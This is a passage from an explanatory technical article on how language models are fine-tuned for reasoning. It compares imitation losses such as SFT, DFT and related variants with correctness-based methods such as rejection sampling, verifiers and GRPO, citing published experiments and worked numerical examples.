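Coverage differs from KL most clearly when solutions are rare. If a demonstrator gives an answer once in 1,000 times, a set of 500 examples will probably not contain it. The model with the lowest loss on those examples then gives that answer zero probability, which makes KL infinite even though the model misses only 0.1% of the demonstrator's answers.

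For one family of models with very many parameters, the bound depends on what Chen, Huang and colleagues call the inherent variance, which is roughly the number of tokens that are hard to predict from the text before them. In a long solution of mostly routine tokens, this can be much smaller than the total number of tokens. Some of the hard tokens are not decisive, such as a free choice between "make" and "hold".

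Chen, Huang and colleagues tested the effect of length by training small transformers to find paths through graphs. The graphs had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers of nodes, and 94% of them had only one valid path. In another 5%, half the layers offered two valid nodes, and the demonstrator chose between them by a rule too hard for the model to learn. At the end of training, KL was proportional to the number of layers, while the coverage profile did not depend on it. This can happen if the model guesses evenly at each choice, which gives the demonstrator's path a probability of 1/16 with 8 layers and 1/4,096 with 24. The KL from these graphs triples, but with N = 10 the uncovered share of all graphs is 5% in both cases.

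The theorem applies to the model that minimises the loss exactly. Chen, Huang and colleagues found that with a single pass of plain stochastic gradient descent, the basic training procedure, coverage can get worse as solutions get longer. In their analysis, dividing the gradient by its size at each update removes this dependence on length. They suspect that Adam, a commonly used optimiser, has a similar benefit because it also rescales gradients, but they have not proved it.

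### A task in which lower loss means worse coverage

The guarantee can fail when the model can't match the demonstrator. In another graph experiment, Chen, Huang and colleagues first trained a transformer on a varied set of path-finding problems and then fine-tuned it on two kinds of problem. Each graph had eight intermediate layers, two of which offered a choice between an even-numbered and an odd-numbered node. In 90% of the graphs, the demonstrator chose the even node in even layers and the odd node in odd layers. In the other 10%, it did the opposite. Telling the two kinds apart required a calculation on half the nodes in the graph, which was too difficult for the model to learn during fine-tuning.

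KL fell throughout fine-tuning. Coverage improved at first and then got worse, because the model increasingly neglected the less common kind of graph. Across the saved checkpoints, KL and coverage predicted success about equally well when the number of attempts was small. With more attempts, coverage predicted it better.

To see why, suppose we simplify the task so that a model can't distinguish the two kinds and only has to divide its probability between the two paths.

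| Probabilities of the common and the rare choice | KL | Cov(5) | pass@1 | pass@8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 nats | 0% | 50% | 99.6% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 nats | 10% | 82% | 95.7% |

The second model has the lower loss and is much more accurate on its first attempt. With eight attempts, it does worse than the first, because it rarely samples the path that one graph in ten requires. The falls in pass@k during SFT on mathematics follow the same pattern, and Chen, Huang and colleagues cite them as a motivation for their work. Their theorem does not rule out such falls, and it implies little about a model flexible enough to memorise its training set over many epochs.

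One proposal is to choose among checkpoints by a tournament instead of by lowest validation loss. For each checkpoint and each rival, the developer computes the share of held-out solutions to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability as the checkpoint does. The winner is the checkpoint whose largest share against any rival is smallest. In the graph experiment, this picked better checkpoints for repeated attempts than KL did. The tournament uses only the probabilities of reference solutions, so it needs no checker, although the user will need one later to choose among the attempts.

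### When teacher forcing hides the decisive step

All these guarantees assume that training finds a model with a loss near the minimum. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a simple path-finding task on which it doesn't. The graph is a star, with several arms of equal length meeting at a central node. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the centre and a goal, the node at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to the goal.

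Only the first step from the centre is difficult, because the model has to work out which arm leads to the goal. After that, each node has just one onward connection, which the model can look up in the prompt. Teacher forcing makes this lookup available from the start of training. When the model predicts the third node on the path, its input already includes the second node of the reference, so it can predict the third without working out where the path leads. It quickly learns to predict all the later nodes this way, and these tokens then contribute almost nothing to the loss. The only remaining signal comes from the first step, where the model would have to learn the entire search from a single token.

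Bachmann and Nagarajan found that trained models followed an arm perfectly once they were on it but chose the arm at random. With five arms, the model reaches the goal 20% of the time. The first step determines whether it succeeds, so errors do not build up along the path. The loss for the whole path is 1.6 nats, all of it on one token. If the demonstrator is always right, a loss of that size guarantees an accuracy of exactly 20%. Coverage is fairly good, since 21 attempts would find the right arm about 99% of the time. But the model has not learned to solve the problem, and more examples of the same kind did not help.

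The models learned the task when they were trained on the same paths written backwards, from the goal to the centre. Starting from the goal, each node has only one connection leading towards the centre, so no step requires a search.

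## Can the imitation loss be changed so that it favours correctness?

Several recent methods still use the reference solution as the only guide to what is correct, but change how much each of its tokens affects training. Most of them reduce the effect of tokens to which the model assigns low probability, because these tokens are often matters of style. This can raise accuracy in mathematics considerably, but it can also stop a model from learning a subject that is new to it.

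### The reward hidden in the ordinary loss

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrive at their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), by rewriting SFT as a kind of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model samples solutions y, a reward function r scores them, and training moves the weights in the direction

average over sampled y of r(x, y) × ∇ log p(y | x)

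where ∇ log p(y | x) is the change in the weights that raises the log-probability of y fastest. SFT samples nothing and simply moves the weights in the direction ∇ log p(y* | x), where y* is the reference. But we can write this as a sum over all possible texts, in which every text except the reference counts as zero:

∇ log p(y* | x) = Σ 1[y = y*] × ∇ log p(y | x)

The symbol 1[y = y*] is one if y is the reference and zero otherwise. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(y | x) gives

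Σ p(y | x) × ( 1[y = y*] / p(y | x) ) × ∇ log p(y | x)

A sum weighted by p(y | x) is an average over texts sampled from the model, so this sum has the same form as the reinforcement learning update. The reward is the part in brackets, which equals 1/p(y | x) if the text exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

In the pen problem, the correct solution "12 × 14 = 168, minus 30 leaves 138" therefore gets no reward. Copying the reference gets a reward of 1 divided by the probability the model gives it, which is about 8 for a probability of 0.12 and a million for a probability of one in a million. Wu and colleagues attribute unstable updates and poor generalisation to this division.

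The algebra is correct, but talk of enormous rewards is a little misleading. SFT trains on the reference directly instead of waiting for the model to sample it, and the tiny chance of sampling it exactly offsets the large reward. The slope of the loss at a reference token's logit is 1 − p in size, where p is the token's probability, so it never exceeds one. Improbable tokens still dominate, but more mildly, since a reference token with a probability of 0.01 has a slope of 0.99, about as much as ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 combined.

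### Multiplying by the token's probability

DFT cancels the division by multiplying each token's loss by its probability:

ℓ = −[p] log p

The brackets mean that training treats this factor as a constant when computing the slope. The size of the slope becomes p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 for the token at 0.01 and 0.09 for a token at 0.9. The improbable token now has about a ninth of the effect of the probable one. In the reinforcement learning version of the formula, the reward for an exact copy becomes one, while any other correct solution still has a reward of zero.

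The derivation strictly calls for multiplying the loss by the probability of the whole solution. For 1,000 tokens at 0.9 each, that probability is about 10⁻⁴⁶, which is too small to be practical, so Wu and colleagues weight each token separately. When they tried the whole-solution version on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy was 15.8%, compared with 15.9% before training and 31.6% with the token version. The version closest to the theory therefore did not improve accuracy, which suggests that DFT works because of how it treats individual tokens.

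In their main experiment, they trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a large collection of math problems. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
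| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

On some benchmarks, SFT lowered a model's score while DFT raised it. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 15.9% to 12.6% on OlympiadBench after SFT, while DFT raised the same base model to 27.1%. The same happened in programming, where SFT on general instruction data lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 62.2% to 54.9% on the HumanEval benchmark and DFT raised it to 67.7%. DFT did better than SFT at all four learning rates that the team tried on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so a badly chosen rate for SFT does not explain the gap.

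Some of the improvement for the Llama models probably comes from learning how to respond to the test at all. On a 500-problem MATH test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.9% before training, 16.9% after SFT on 100,000 solutions and 27.4% after DFT. In the *Shape of Thought* experiments, the same model solved 19% of MATH problems with no training and four worked examples in its prompt, so SFT did no better than prompting with examples.

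Better data can help about as much as a better loss. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on checked reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, ordinary SFT reached 29.2%, close to DFT's result on the original data. Training on the new traces with DFT reached 38.2%.

### A family of losses

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, place the ordinary loss and DFT in one family, with a single adjustable number α:

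ℓ = (1 − p^α) / α

As α approaches zero, this loss becomes −log p. With α = 1 it is 1 − p, which has the same slope as DFT. In general, the slope with respect to the reference token's logit has magnitude p^α (1 − p), so a larger α shifts the training signal towards tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

| Probability of the reference token | Slope for −log p | Slope for α = 1 | Slope for α = 10 |
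| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.035 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.009 |

The confidence-limiting loss of Chen, Raventós and colleagues works in the opposite direction, since it weakens training on answers that are already probable.

In mathematics, the choice of α made a large difference. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 14.97% on five benchmarks before training, 17.00% after training with −log p, and 32.75% after training with 1 − p. Li, Qiu and colleagues report 31.50% with α = 10, although that loss gives almost no weight to tokens with a probability below 0.5.

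The team also tested a simpler change, keeping the ordinary −log p but leaving out every reference token to which the model gave a probability below 0.2. The average was 32.04%, nearly the same as with 1 − p, and the result on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was slightly better (38.2% against 36.5%). So most of the gain came from not training on improbable tokens. In another experiment, training only on the 10% of tokens to which the original model gave the highest probabilities also clearly beat ordinary SFT. A model can learn very little new mathematics from tokens it already predicts almost perfectly, so these results fit the view that SFT in mathematics mostly brings out existing skills.

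Improbable tokens may do harm because much of ordinary SFT goes into replacing the model's own way of writing with someone else's, and the model reasons less well in the unfamiliar style. Wu and colleagues found that the training tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT were generally connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. *Don't Force the Fit* (2026) also reports that improbable tokens in reasoning demonstrations often reflect style or one particular way of writing a solution. It proposes the Bounded Log-Likelihood Loss, which limits how much improbable tokens can contribute to the gradient but otherwise behaves like the ordinary loss, and adds no setting to tune. The paper reports better results on reasoning benchmarks across models of several sizes.

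The new loss is still no better as a measure of correctness. With α = 1, it depends only on how many reference tokens the model is expected to get right, given the reference tokens before each one. In the earlier example with 100 tokens and one decisive token, model A would get 90.0 tokens right on average, model B 90.5 and model C 93.3. The new loss therefore ranks C clearly first, although C answers correctly 1% of the time and A 90% of the time. The logarithm penalises a very improbable decisive token heavily, whereas under 1 − p no single token can add more than 1 to the loss. The accuracy gains must come from the starting model, which already gives most decisive tokens a high probability and which training with the new loss disturbs less.

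### When the model knows little about the subject

The ranking of the losses reverses if the model starts with almost no relevant knowledge. Li, Qiu and colleagues showed this with figfont puzzles, in which keyboard characters form the large letters of a word and the model must name the word. Before training, the average probability of a reference token was about 0.01 on these puzzles, compared with 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in mathematics.

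Qwen2.5-7B named 35.2% of the words exactly after training with −log p and none after training with 1 − p. Training with 1 − p also lowered the string similarity between its answers and the right ones from 45 to 10 on a 100-point scale. The other three models learned little with either loss, naming about 1% of the words with −log p and none with 1 − p.

The slopes explain most of this. Suppose a model gives the right number, 138, a probability of 0.01 and a wrong number, 148, a probability of 0.99. The ordinary loss raises the logit of 138 and lowers the logit of 148, each with a slope of 0.99. With the new loss, both slopes shrink to 0.0099, so it barely corrects the model where it is most wrong. Lowering the loss 1 − p means raising the average probability of the training tokens, yet the model trained with −log p ended with a higher average on the puzzles.

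Wu and colleagues found a less extreme case in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. They explain that weighting by the model's confidence reinforces what it already predicts. Unfamiliar facts and unusual wording both appear as improbable tokens, so a method that ignores unusual wording also ignores unfamiliar facts.

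Medical reasoning lies in between. The average starting probability was about 0.5, and the two losses gave similar results across ten benchmarks (47.2% for −log p and 45.9% for 1 − p with Llama-3.1-8B). Li, Qiu and colleagues suggest that developers measure the model's average probability on the training data before choosing a loss. This is sensible and takes little compute, but they also warn that a model can be confident and wrong, in which case developers who relied on the measurement would choose the wrong loss.

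### Long reasoning traces

The new loss does not always work better on mathematics either. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* compared −log p with −p, which has the same slope as 1 − p, on three sets of math solutions averaging 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. Models using −p did better when trained on the short solutions, but their accuracy dropped steeply when they were trained on the longest ones. Models using −log p kept improving as the solutions got longer.

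The long traces contain many words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which introduce a check or a new approach. A model that has never reasoned this way assigns them low probability, and −p treats them like any other improbable wording. After training on the long traces with −p, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B averaged more than 20,000 tokens per response, compared with roughly 14,000 and 13,000 with −log p. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had not learned difficult transitions, including when to stop.

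This seems to conflict with the DFT result on DeepSeek-R1's traces, which are also long. However, Wu and colleagues used no traces longer than 8,192 tokens, and their standard tests stop each response at 4,096. A model that reasons at length loses much of its advantage under such a limit. The two results also come from different models, so the point at which −p becomes harmful is uncertain.

### Training on the answer alone

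Another approach selects tokens by their place in the solution. In *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025) introduce SFTKey, which uses tags to separate the reasoning from the final answer and trains in two stages. The first stage is ordinary SFT on the tagged text. In the second, the reference's reasoning stays in the model's context, but only the tokens in the answer section count towards the loss.

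The headline improvement of 10.05% for Qwen3-8B is a relative increase in a score that weights accuracy at 70% and adherence to the format at 30%. Accuracy alone rose by 7.2 percentage points. The table gives average accuracy on four datasets, followed by the share of responses in the required format.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT without tags | 70.7% / 90.7% | 67.2% / 96.0% | 57.6% / 94.4% |
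| SFT with tags | 73.0% / 97.2% | 67.0% / 96.0% | 55.7% / 95.6% |
| Answer tokens only | 70.9% / 75.1% | 71.8% / 0.0% | 62.8% / 6.8% |
| SFTKey | 77.9% / 99.6% | 73.7% / 96.3% | 61.1% / 90.8% |

Models trained on answer tokens alone often failed to use the required format. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B used it in 59.1% of its responses, compared with 99.8% after SFT with tags, and Qwen2.5-7B never used it on any dataset. Yet all five models in the study were at least as accurate as with ordinary SFT. This may be because training only on the answers leaves the model's own way of reasoning largely unchanged, much as DFT does.

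The average gain from SFTKey can come mostly from one dataset. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy on OpenR1-Math, a set of harder math problems, rose from 51.8% to 81.2%, while accuracy on each of the other three datasets changed by less than one point. Part of that rise may come from better formatting, since the share of well-formed responses on OpenR1-Math rose from 84.6% to 98.4%. Extra training could also explain some of the improvement, because SFTKey adds a training stage and Shi and colleagues do not compare it with ordinary SFT of the same total length.

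A more basic objection is that the answer tokens are usually the wrong ones to emphasise. In the pen solution, the model can copy the closing 138 from the reference's reasoning, and the second stage leaves out the decisive tokens in that reasoning. Shi and colleagues show that answer-only training eventually reaches a lower loss on answer tokens than ordinary SFT, but that loss only measures how well the model predicts the answer after reading correct reasoning.

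The probability of the reference answer is more informative when the model has written the reasoning itself. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) studies this probability and its logarithm as rewards in reinforcement learning. If the reference answer is 138 but the model's reasoning leads to 128, the model will probably give 138 a low probability, so the attempt earns a low reward. The method needs a reference answer but no task-specific checker.

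### A teacher that scores the model's own text

On-policy distillation, the last stage in DeepSeek's account of the usual sequence, also trains on text that the model has written, but it replaces the reference solution with a second model, the teacher. The model in training, called the student, writes a solution. The teacher then reads it and computes the probability it would have given each token after the same earlier text. A common form of the loss is

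L = Σ [ log p_student(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

averaged over solutions that the student writes. This is the KL divergence with the two models' roles exchanged, and it is zero only when the student matches the teacher.

Suppose the student writes "14 boxes of 12 pens make 158 pens" and gives 158 a probability of 0.6, while the teacher gives it 0.001. That token adds 6.4 nats to the loss. The student then correctly subtracts 30 from 158 and writes 128. If both models give 128 a probability of 0.9 after "158 − 30 =", that token adds nothing. The loss therefore penalises the token where the mistake occurred. The student also gets this correction on the kind of text it will produce in use, which teacher forcing can't provide.

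The method still trains the student to match the teacher's habits. If the student writes "hold" with probability 0.6 where the teacher would write it with probability 0.05, the loss rises by 2.5 nats, although the word makes no difference to the answer. If the teacher tends to write 148 after "168 − 30 =", training pushes the student towards 148, even though the correct result is 138. No term in the loss depends on whether the answer is right, so the method favours correctness only as far as the teacher does.

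Exchanging the teacher's and student's roles in the loss changes what an imperfect student learns. If the teacher solves the pen problem one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time, a student that always uses the first way has a loss of 0.36 nats. Under ordinary imitation of the teacher's solutions, its loss would be infinite because it gives the second way no probability. With on-policy distillation, a student can therefore have a low loss if its solutions are always right but vary little.

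### Telling right references from wrong ones

The reweighted losses depend on a reference token only through the probabilities that the model gives. If 138 and 148 both have a probability of 0.3 after "168 − 30 =", then SFT, DFT and every other loss in the α family push equally hard towards whichever number the reference contains. If the model already prefers the wrong number, weighting by confidence strengthens the push towards it relative to the push towards the correct number. With 148 at 0.7 and 138 at 0.05, DFT has a slope of 0.21 when the reference contains 148 and 0.05 when it contains 138, compared with 0.30 and 0.95 for ordinary SFT.

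Reweighting can still suppress errors that are rare in the training data. In the earlier example, where nine solutions have 138 and one has 148, −log p trains the model to repeat the error one time in ten. The loss 1 − p is lowest when the model gives 138 a probability of one, so it effectively trains the model to always give the majority answer. This helps if most references are right, but it would also make the model repeat a common error every time. It could also eliminate a valid but less common method, which might lower pass@k.

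In practice, replacing −log p with −p did little to offset the effect of wrong traces. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* tested Qwen3-4B-Base on the problems used for fine-tuning, where it had scored 13.1% before fine-tuning. With −log p, it reached 36.4% after training on right traces and 34.6% after training on wrong ones. With −p, it reached 35.4% and 34.1%.

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues used a checker to add information about correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote four solutions to each of 100,000 problems, and they kept the roughly 140,000 that were correct. DFT on these solutions gave an average accuracy of 35.4%, compared with 31.6% on the NuminaMath references. Correctness may not account for the whole difference, because the training set was also larger and the solutions were in the model's own style. Both runs used the same loss, and the checker excluded the wrong solutions.

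## What training signal would target correctness?

A training signal aimed at correctness must meet three conditions. It must score responses that the model itself writes, because those are what a user will see. The score must depend on whether the result is right. And two right responses must get the same score even if they use different words. SFT on a reference solution meets none of these. On-policy distillation meets the first, but its score comes from a teacher's probabilities, which can favour a wrong answer. A checker's verdict on a sampled solution meets all three. For example, the checker passes "12 × 14 = 168, minus 30 leaves 138" and fails a near copy of the reference that ends in 148.

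The verdict on a finished text is either one or zero. It provides no gradient, so the training code can't work out from the verdict alone how to change the model's weights.

### The gradient of accuracy

If r(y) is one when solution y passes the checker and zero when it fails, the accuracy on a problem is

Accuracy(x) = Σ p(y | x) × r(y)

A change in the weights alters p but not r, so only p needs a slope. Since the derivative of log p is ∇p / p, we can replace ∇p with p × ∇log p:

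∇Accuracy(x) = Σ p(y | x) × r(y) × ∇log p(y | x)

This is the policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Wu and colleagues derived DFT from the policy gradient formula. The training code can estimate the gradient by sampling solutions from the model. Each correct sample contributes its ordinary SFT direction, and each wrong sample contributes nothing. If two of eight samples are correct, the estimate is the sum of their SFT directions divided by eight.

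Training on correct samples favours correctness over wording, even though it treats each token just as SFT would, because the samples come from the model. Suppose that after "14 boxes of 12 pens" the model gives "make" a probability of 0.6 and "hold" 0.4, and that the choice doesn't affect the answer. Then 60% of correct samples also contain "make". Training pushes the logit of "make" up by 0.4 in those samples and down by 0.6 in the other 40%, so the pushes cancel on average. Now suppose that after "168 − 30 =" the model gives 138 a probability of 0.6 and 148 a probability of 0.4. Every correct sample that reaches this point has 138, so training always pushes its logit up by 0.4. Training on an outside reference that always has "make" would push "make" up as hard as 138.

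### Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions

The simplest way to use this result is to sample solutions, discard the wrong ones and run SFT on the rest. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *STaR*, and they point out that discarding wrong samples has the same effect as the zero reward in the policy gradient. They prompt the model with a few worked examples, have it write reasoning and an answer for every training question, and fine-tune on the responses with correct answers. The improved model then attempts all the questions again. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model to limit overfitting.

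STaR only approximates the policy gradient. It takes the most probable token at every step instead of sampling, and it makes many updates on solutions from a model that is soon out of date.

Zelikman and colleagues found that the loop eventually stops solving new problems, because a problem the model always fails contributes no training data. For those problems, they added the right answer to the prompt as a hint and asked the model for reasoning that leads to it. They then removed the hint and trained on the response as if the model had produced it unaided. With this addition, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The same model fine-tuned to give answers directly scored 12.5 percentage points lower, and a fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored 73.0%.

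Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, applied a similar method to GSM8K and called it rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned each LLaMA model on the human-written solutions, then sampled 100 solutions to every training problem. They removed solutions with a wrong answer or calculation, and kept only one of those that used the same list of equations. Finally, they trained the original model on the human solutions and the new ones together.

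| Model | SFT | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Right samples per problem (of 100) | Distinct equation lists per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model generated the most correct solutions, but training on them did not improve its accuracy. Yuan and colleagues explain that it had overfitted the training problems and kept generating the same few solutions. Variety also mattered more than quantity in their other tests. Keeping all the duplicates gave about the same accuracy as removing them, while pooling distinct solutions from several models raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to 49.3%. Most of the pooled solutions came from other models, so the policy gradient cannot fully explain the gain, which looks more like the benefit of a larger and more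 varied set of correct demonstrations.

### Choosing among samples with a trained checker

A developer can also leave the model as it is and use correctness to select among its outputs. Training code can compare each answer with a reference, but a user's question comes without one. Cobbe and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate whether a solution is right. They sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and labelled each one only by its final answer, so a solution that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning counted as right. To answer a test problem, they sampled another 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest estimate.

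With the full training set, the verifier raised accuracy by about as much as making the fine-tuned model 30 times larger. It did not help with small training sets, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect this is because it memorises the right answers before it learns to recognise sound reasoning. A verifier that estimated after every token whether the solution would be correct learned more slowly than one that judged only the complete solution, but eventually performed better.

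The verifier probably evaluated solutions quite superficially. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which Cobbe and colleagues suggest may be because verifiers rely on coarse cues. Accuracy also began to fall when the 6-billion-parameter verifier chose from more than 400 solutions, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

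Selection also multiplies the compute needed to answer each question by the number of samples, and it never improves the generator. Training the generator on the verdicts moves that extra compute to training.

### Scoring each attempt against the others

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) updates the model on its current attempts, using the checker's verdict as the reward. The best-known version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, often as large as the language model, to predict the reward an attempt should expect. GRPO replaces this prediction with the average reward of several attempts at the same problem. The score of attempt i, called its advantage, is

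Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model attempts the pen problem eight times and is right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The short solution that begins "12 × 14" gets +1.73, the same as a word-for-word copy of the reference would get. A neat paragraph that ends in the wrong answer, 148, gets −0.58.

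The training code then multiplies every token's SFT gradient by the advantage of the attempt it belongs to. All tokens in an attempt share one score, so if an attempt correctly computes 168 and then subtracts wrongly to get 148, training lowers the probability of both numbers.

Comparing each attempt with the others corrects much of this. Suppose five of the eight attempts contain 168, including the two right ones, and the other three have 158. The advantages for 168 add up to 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +1.7, and those for 158 add up to about −1.7. Training therefore favours the right product, even though three of the attempts that contain it failed. Suppose also that four attempts open with 14 and four with 12, and one in each set is right. The advantages for each opening then add up to zero, so training favours neither.

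But in a group of eight, both right attempts might happen to open with 14. The sum for that opening would then be +2.3, and this update would reinforce a choice that makes no difference. Such accidents average out over many problems, but this takes a lot of sampling. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods because the score depends entirely on the comparison within the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. It also describes a version in which a separate model scores each step, which gives finer credit if the step scores are reliable.

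*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the run that made RLVR widely known. The run applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without any SFT, and produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The checker compared final answers with known ones for mathematics and ran test cases for programming. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 updates. A limit on the size of each update and a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model kept training stable. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

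The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for formatting the attempt with its reasoning between set markers. If every attempt in a group follows the format, the format reward adds the same amount to each total, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. The format reward therefore affects training only while some attempts still break the format.

Leaving the wording free also made DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English with Chinese, since neither problem made an answer wrong. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance. The trade is reasonable for a product that people read, but it shows that rewarding only correctness will not by itself produce good explanations.

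### What wrong attempts add

In the basic policy gradient, wrong attempts contribute nothing, while GRPO gives them negative scores by subtracting the mean reward. This subtraction makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average direction of training. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to one, so the average of ∇log p over the model's own samples is zero, and subtracting a fixed multiple of it has no effect on average. If a model solves a problem nine times out of ten, the basic formula gives each of the nine right attempts a score of one and raises the probability of whatever they happen to contain. After subtraction, each right attempt scores 0.1 and the wrong one scores −0.9, so the wrong attempt has nine times the weight of any single right one.

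Lowering the probability of a wrong token does not identify the right one. Suppose the model gives 148 a probability of 0.6 after "168 − 30 =", the correct answer 138 a probability of 0.3, and other numbers the remaining 0.1. A training step that penalizes 148 lowers its logit in proportion to 0.4 and raises the other logits in proportion to their tokens' probabilities, so 138 gets three quarters of the total increase. If the model's second choice were 128, that wrong answer would get the largest increase instead. Wrong attempts are therefore most useful when the right answer is already a likely alternative.

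Developers can also train on wrong solutions without reinforcement learning. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*. They first applied ordinary SFT to 50,000 correct DeepSeek-R1 traces, chosen because the model being trained gave them low probability. They then added 50,000 wrong traces generated by a lightly fine-tuned version of the same model, chosen because the original model gave them high probability. For each token in the wrong traces, they used the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. Reducing this loss makes the token less probable. The table gives pass@1 averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

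| Fine-tuning method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | The same after RLVR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The same after RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on randomly chosen correct traces | 20.2% | 22.7% | 35.7% | 37.8% |
| SFT on improbable correct traces | 26.2% | 28.4% | 38.8% | 41.3% |
| The same, with wrong traces pushed down | 25.6% | 29.0% | 37.0% | 41.3% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the choice of correct traces. Lowering the probability of incorrect traces slightly reduced accuracy before RLVR and changed it by at most 0.6 points afterwards.

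The gradient of the unlikelihood loss may explain why it added so little. For each token, the gradient with respect to the logit equals p, the probability the model gives that token, so the loss pushes down hardest on the most probable tokens. In a long wrong solution, these are mostly copied numbers, standard phrases and correct routine steps, and the token where the error occurred may get a weaker push than any of them. Mu and colleagues gave this loss a weight of only 0.0001 because larger weights can destabilise training. GRPO also doesn't single out the error within a wrong attempt, but right attempts at the same problem contain many of the same routine tokens, and rewarding them there offsets the penalty.

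The success with improbable traces may be compatible with DFT, even though DFT gives improbable tokens less weight. These are long traces from a much stronger model, and −log p had already done better than −p on that kind of data. Mu and colleagues also preferred longer traces, but found that long traces with high probability helped far less.

### Maximising the likelihood of being right

The policy gradient for a reward of 0 or 1 maximises average accuracy, which is what matters to a person who asks once. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) argue that average accuracy is still a poor training objective because it gives too little weight to hard problems. They propose maximising the average of log p, where p is the probability of solving a problem.

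This objective is maximum likelihood, as in SFT, but it maximizes the probability that the solution is right, whatever its text. In the pen problem, a model might write the reference solution with probability 0.12 and be right 90% of the time. Its imitation loss would be 2.1 nats, but its loss under this objective would be 0.1 nats.

The gradient of log p is ∇p / p, so each problem's accuracy gradient is multiplied by 1/p. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets a weight of 100, and one it solves 90% of the time gets 1.11. Wu and colleagues attributed the instability of SFT to a similar division, but their divisor was the probability of one exact text, which is nearly always tiny for a long solution, whereas p is the total probability of all correct solutions.

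Tajwar and colleagues also show how the objective relates to repeated attempts. Expanding the logarithm as a series in the failure rate gives

log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)² / 2 + (1 − p)³ / 3 + … ]

Each power (1 − p)ᵏ equals one minus pass@k, so the gradient is

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Since ∇pass@k equals k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p, the k-th term gives ∇p a weight of (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. These weights sum to 1/p over all terms and to (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ) / p over the first T terms.

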